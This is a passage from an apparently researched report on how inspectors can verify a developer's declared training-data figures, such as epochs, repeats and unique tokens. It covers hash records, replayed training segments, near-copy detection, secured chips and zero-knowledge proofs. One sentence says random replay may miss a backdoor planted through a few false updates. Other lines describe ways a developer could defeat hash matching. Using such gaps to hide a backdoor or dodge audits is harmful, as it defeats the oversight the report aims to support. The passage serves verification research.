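Repeats can be almost undetectable when they are consecutive, as in Chai and Xiong's runs. A plausible reason is that the model forgets a block after its consecutive repeats end, whereas training returns to the block in every epoch when the repeats are spread out. Strong weight decay and random masking also limit memorisation, so they would probably shrink the gap too.

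A small gap is therefore weak evidence either way. A large gap is better evidence that the model has memorised its training text, but it doesn't give the number of passes.

### Counting repeats in a hashed record

To count passes, a verifier needs a record of the training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model. The developer keeps the data, the code and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

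Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document. The hashes and a random number together determine the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document changes the whole order, so the developer can't train on one dataset and later find another that fits the same checkpoints. The method also works for training over several epochs.

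An inspector can count repeats by comparing hashes, without reading any text. Suppose the record lists documents with the hashes a, b, c, d, a, b, a, e. The model processed eight documents, five of them unique. Document a appears three times, b twice, and c, d and e once each. With the length of each document, the inspector can use these counts to calculate the number of unique tokens and build a repeat-count table.

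To check declared unique tokens and epochs, the training record has to identify the text itself. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that lists the document IDs used at each step and links the entries in a hash chain, so that changing one entry invalidates all later ones. A developer could still give the same text two IDs, and repeated text would then be counted as unique. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded, and the paper acknowledges that the ledger doesn't verify the training itself.

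### Re-running part of the training

An inspector can test whether the record is true by loading a checkpoint, training on the documents listed for the next segment, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware noise normally causes small differences, but the difference should be larger if the developer used other documents.

Choi and colleagues also propose a test for every segment that requires less compute. Memorization of a text is strongest just after a model trains on it, so the checkpoint after a segment should predict that segment's text unusually well. With 1 percent of the data, their new tests use about 1.3 percent of the original training compute. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, this approach detected missing data but not undeclared additions. Re-running the segment did reveal the additions.

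The low-compute test should therefore catch a developer who repeats old text but records new text, because the model never trained on the recorded text. A developer who trains on new text but records repeats is probably harder to catch this way, since the model already memorized the recorded text in an earlier pass. Choi and colleagues caution that the tests may need adjusting for training with many epochs.

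Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original training, so inspectors have to sample. If a share q of the segments is false and inspectors re-run k segments at random, the probability of missing every false one is (1 − q)^k. When 10 percent are false, re-running 22 segments gives a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. When 1 percent are false, the same chance requires 230 segments. The developer must commit to its checkpoints before learning which segments the inspectors will choose, as *OVIG* (2026) requires.

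Liu and Sharma (2026) automated much of this in *Training Witnesses*. Their program records hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the model at every update, signs each entry, and replays a random 1 percent of updates during training. It slowed training by at most 19 percent in the main multi-chip tests, which used models of up to 2 billion parameters.

Replaying a random sample of training updates is more likely to catch a false claim about repetition than a hidden backdoor. A backdoor may need only a few false updates, while a false claim about repetition has to cover many before it changes a capability estimate. If a developer mislabelled the data in 1 percent of a run's 100,000 updates, the probability that a replay of 1 percent of the updates would miss every mislabelled one is about 1 in 23,000.

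This calculation relies on accurate records from the recording program. The program runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but a state with full control of its data centres is a much stronger adversary.

### Near copies and paraphrases

A true record can still give a misleading count of repeats, because hashes match only identical text. Nik Khah found that a 140-word paragraph from a famous novel typically had no exact copies in the training data, although the novel itself appeared many times. Editions differ in punctuation and line breaks, so the number of exact copies is only a minimum for how often a text repeats.

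Liu and Sharma's record does better with lightly edited copies because it also hashes every short run of tokens (32 tokens in their sample code). Changing one token in a 700-token article affects at most 32 of its 669 runs, so at least 95 percent still match. A developer could remove every match by changing one token in every 32, and a paraphrase would have few matches or none. Tokenizing the same text differently would also break the matches.

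To find near copies reliably, an inspector needs to search the text itself using an agreed deduplication rule. Hashes still help by proving that the text being searched is the text in the training record. For paraphrases, an inspector could ask the developer to name the source of each one and re-run the generating model on a sample. Neither method can determine whether two independently written texts have the same meaning.

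### Secured hardware and cryptographic proofs

Few developers would hand their full dataset to a regulator, let alone a rival. Choi and colleagues suggest disclosing only hashes at first, then running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. An approved program could search the full text there and release only the counts.

Secured chips could also link those counts to the training run. In the scheme from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the developer declares which parts of a chip's memory hold the model and the training data, and the hardware certifies the workload. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), secured chips should be able to support claims about the amount and type of training data. A tampered chip could still exchange data without logging it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one design,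 a tamper-proof processor added to existing chips, could be ready in under two years, but they expect most verification methods to need years of research.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove the result of a calculation without revealing its inputs, might eventually reduce the need for trusted hardware. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses them to show that each batch came from a committed dataset, with a certificate for every epoch. It covers only fine-tuning that changes a small set of parameters.

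*zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles larger models, taking 131 seconds for the operations it covers at 13 billion parameters. It proves only how well the finished model performs on chosen text, so it can't count repeats, but it could make a declared held-out loss more credible because the developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test text.

| Declared figure | Available check | Access needed | What it misses |
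|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | Compare chip-hours with 6ND | Hardware records and active parameters | Small errors; fresh text versus repeats |
| Active and total parameters | Inspect the model's weights and design | The model, possibly on a trusted cluster | Anything about the data |
| Epochs, without training records | Membership tests and loss gaps | Token probabilities, known training text and matched new text; ideally a close reference model | Exact counts; consecutive repeats |
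| Epochs and tokens by repeat count | Count matching hashes and re-run random segments | Training record, checkpoints, data for the chosen segments and suitable hardware | Altered copies; a few false updates |
| Unique tokens and deduplication rule | Apply the rule to text that matches the hashes | Full training text, possibly on a trusted cluster | Paraphrases and translations |
| Paraphrases and other synthetic tokens | Trace samples to their sources and re-run the generator | Source text, generation records and the generating model | Synthetic text from unknown outside sources |
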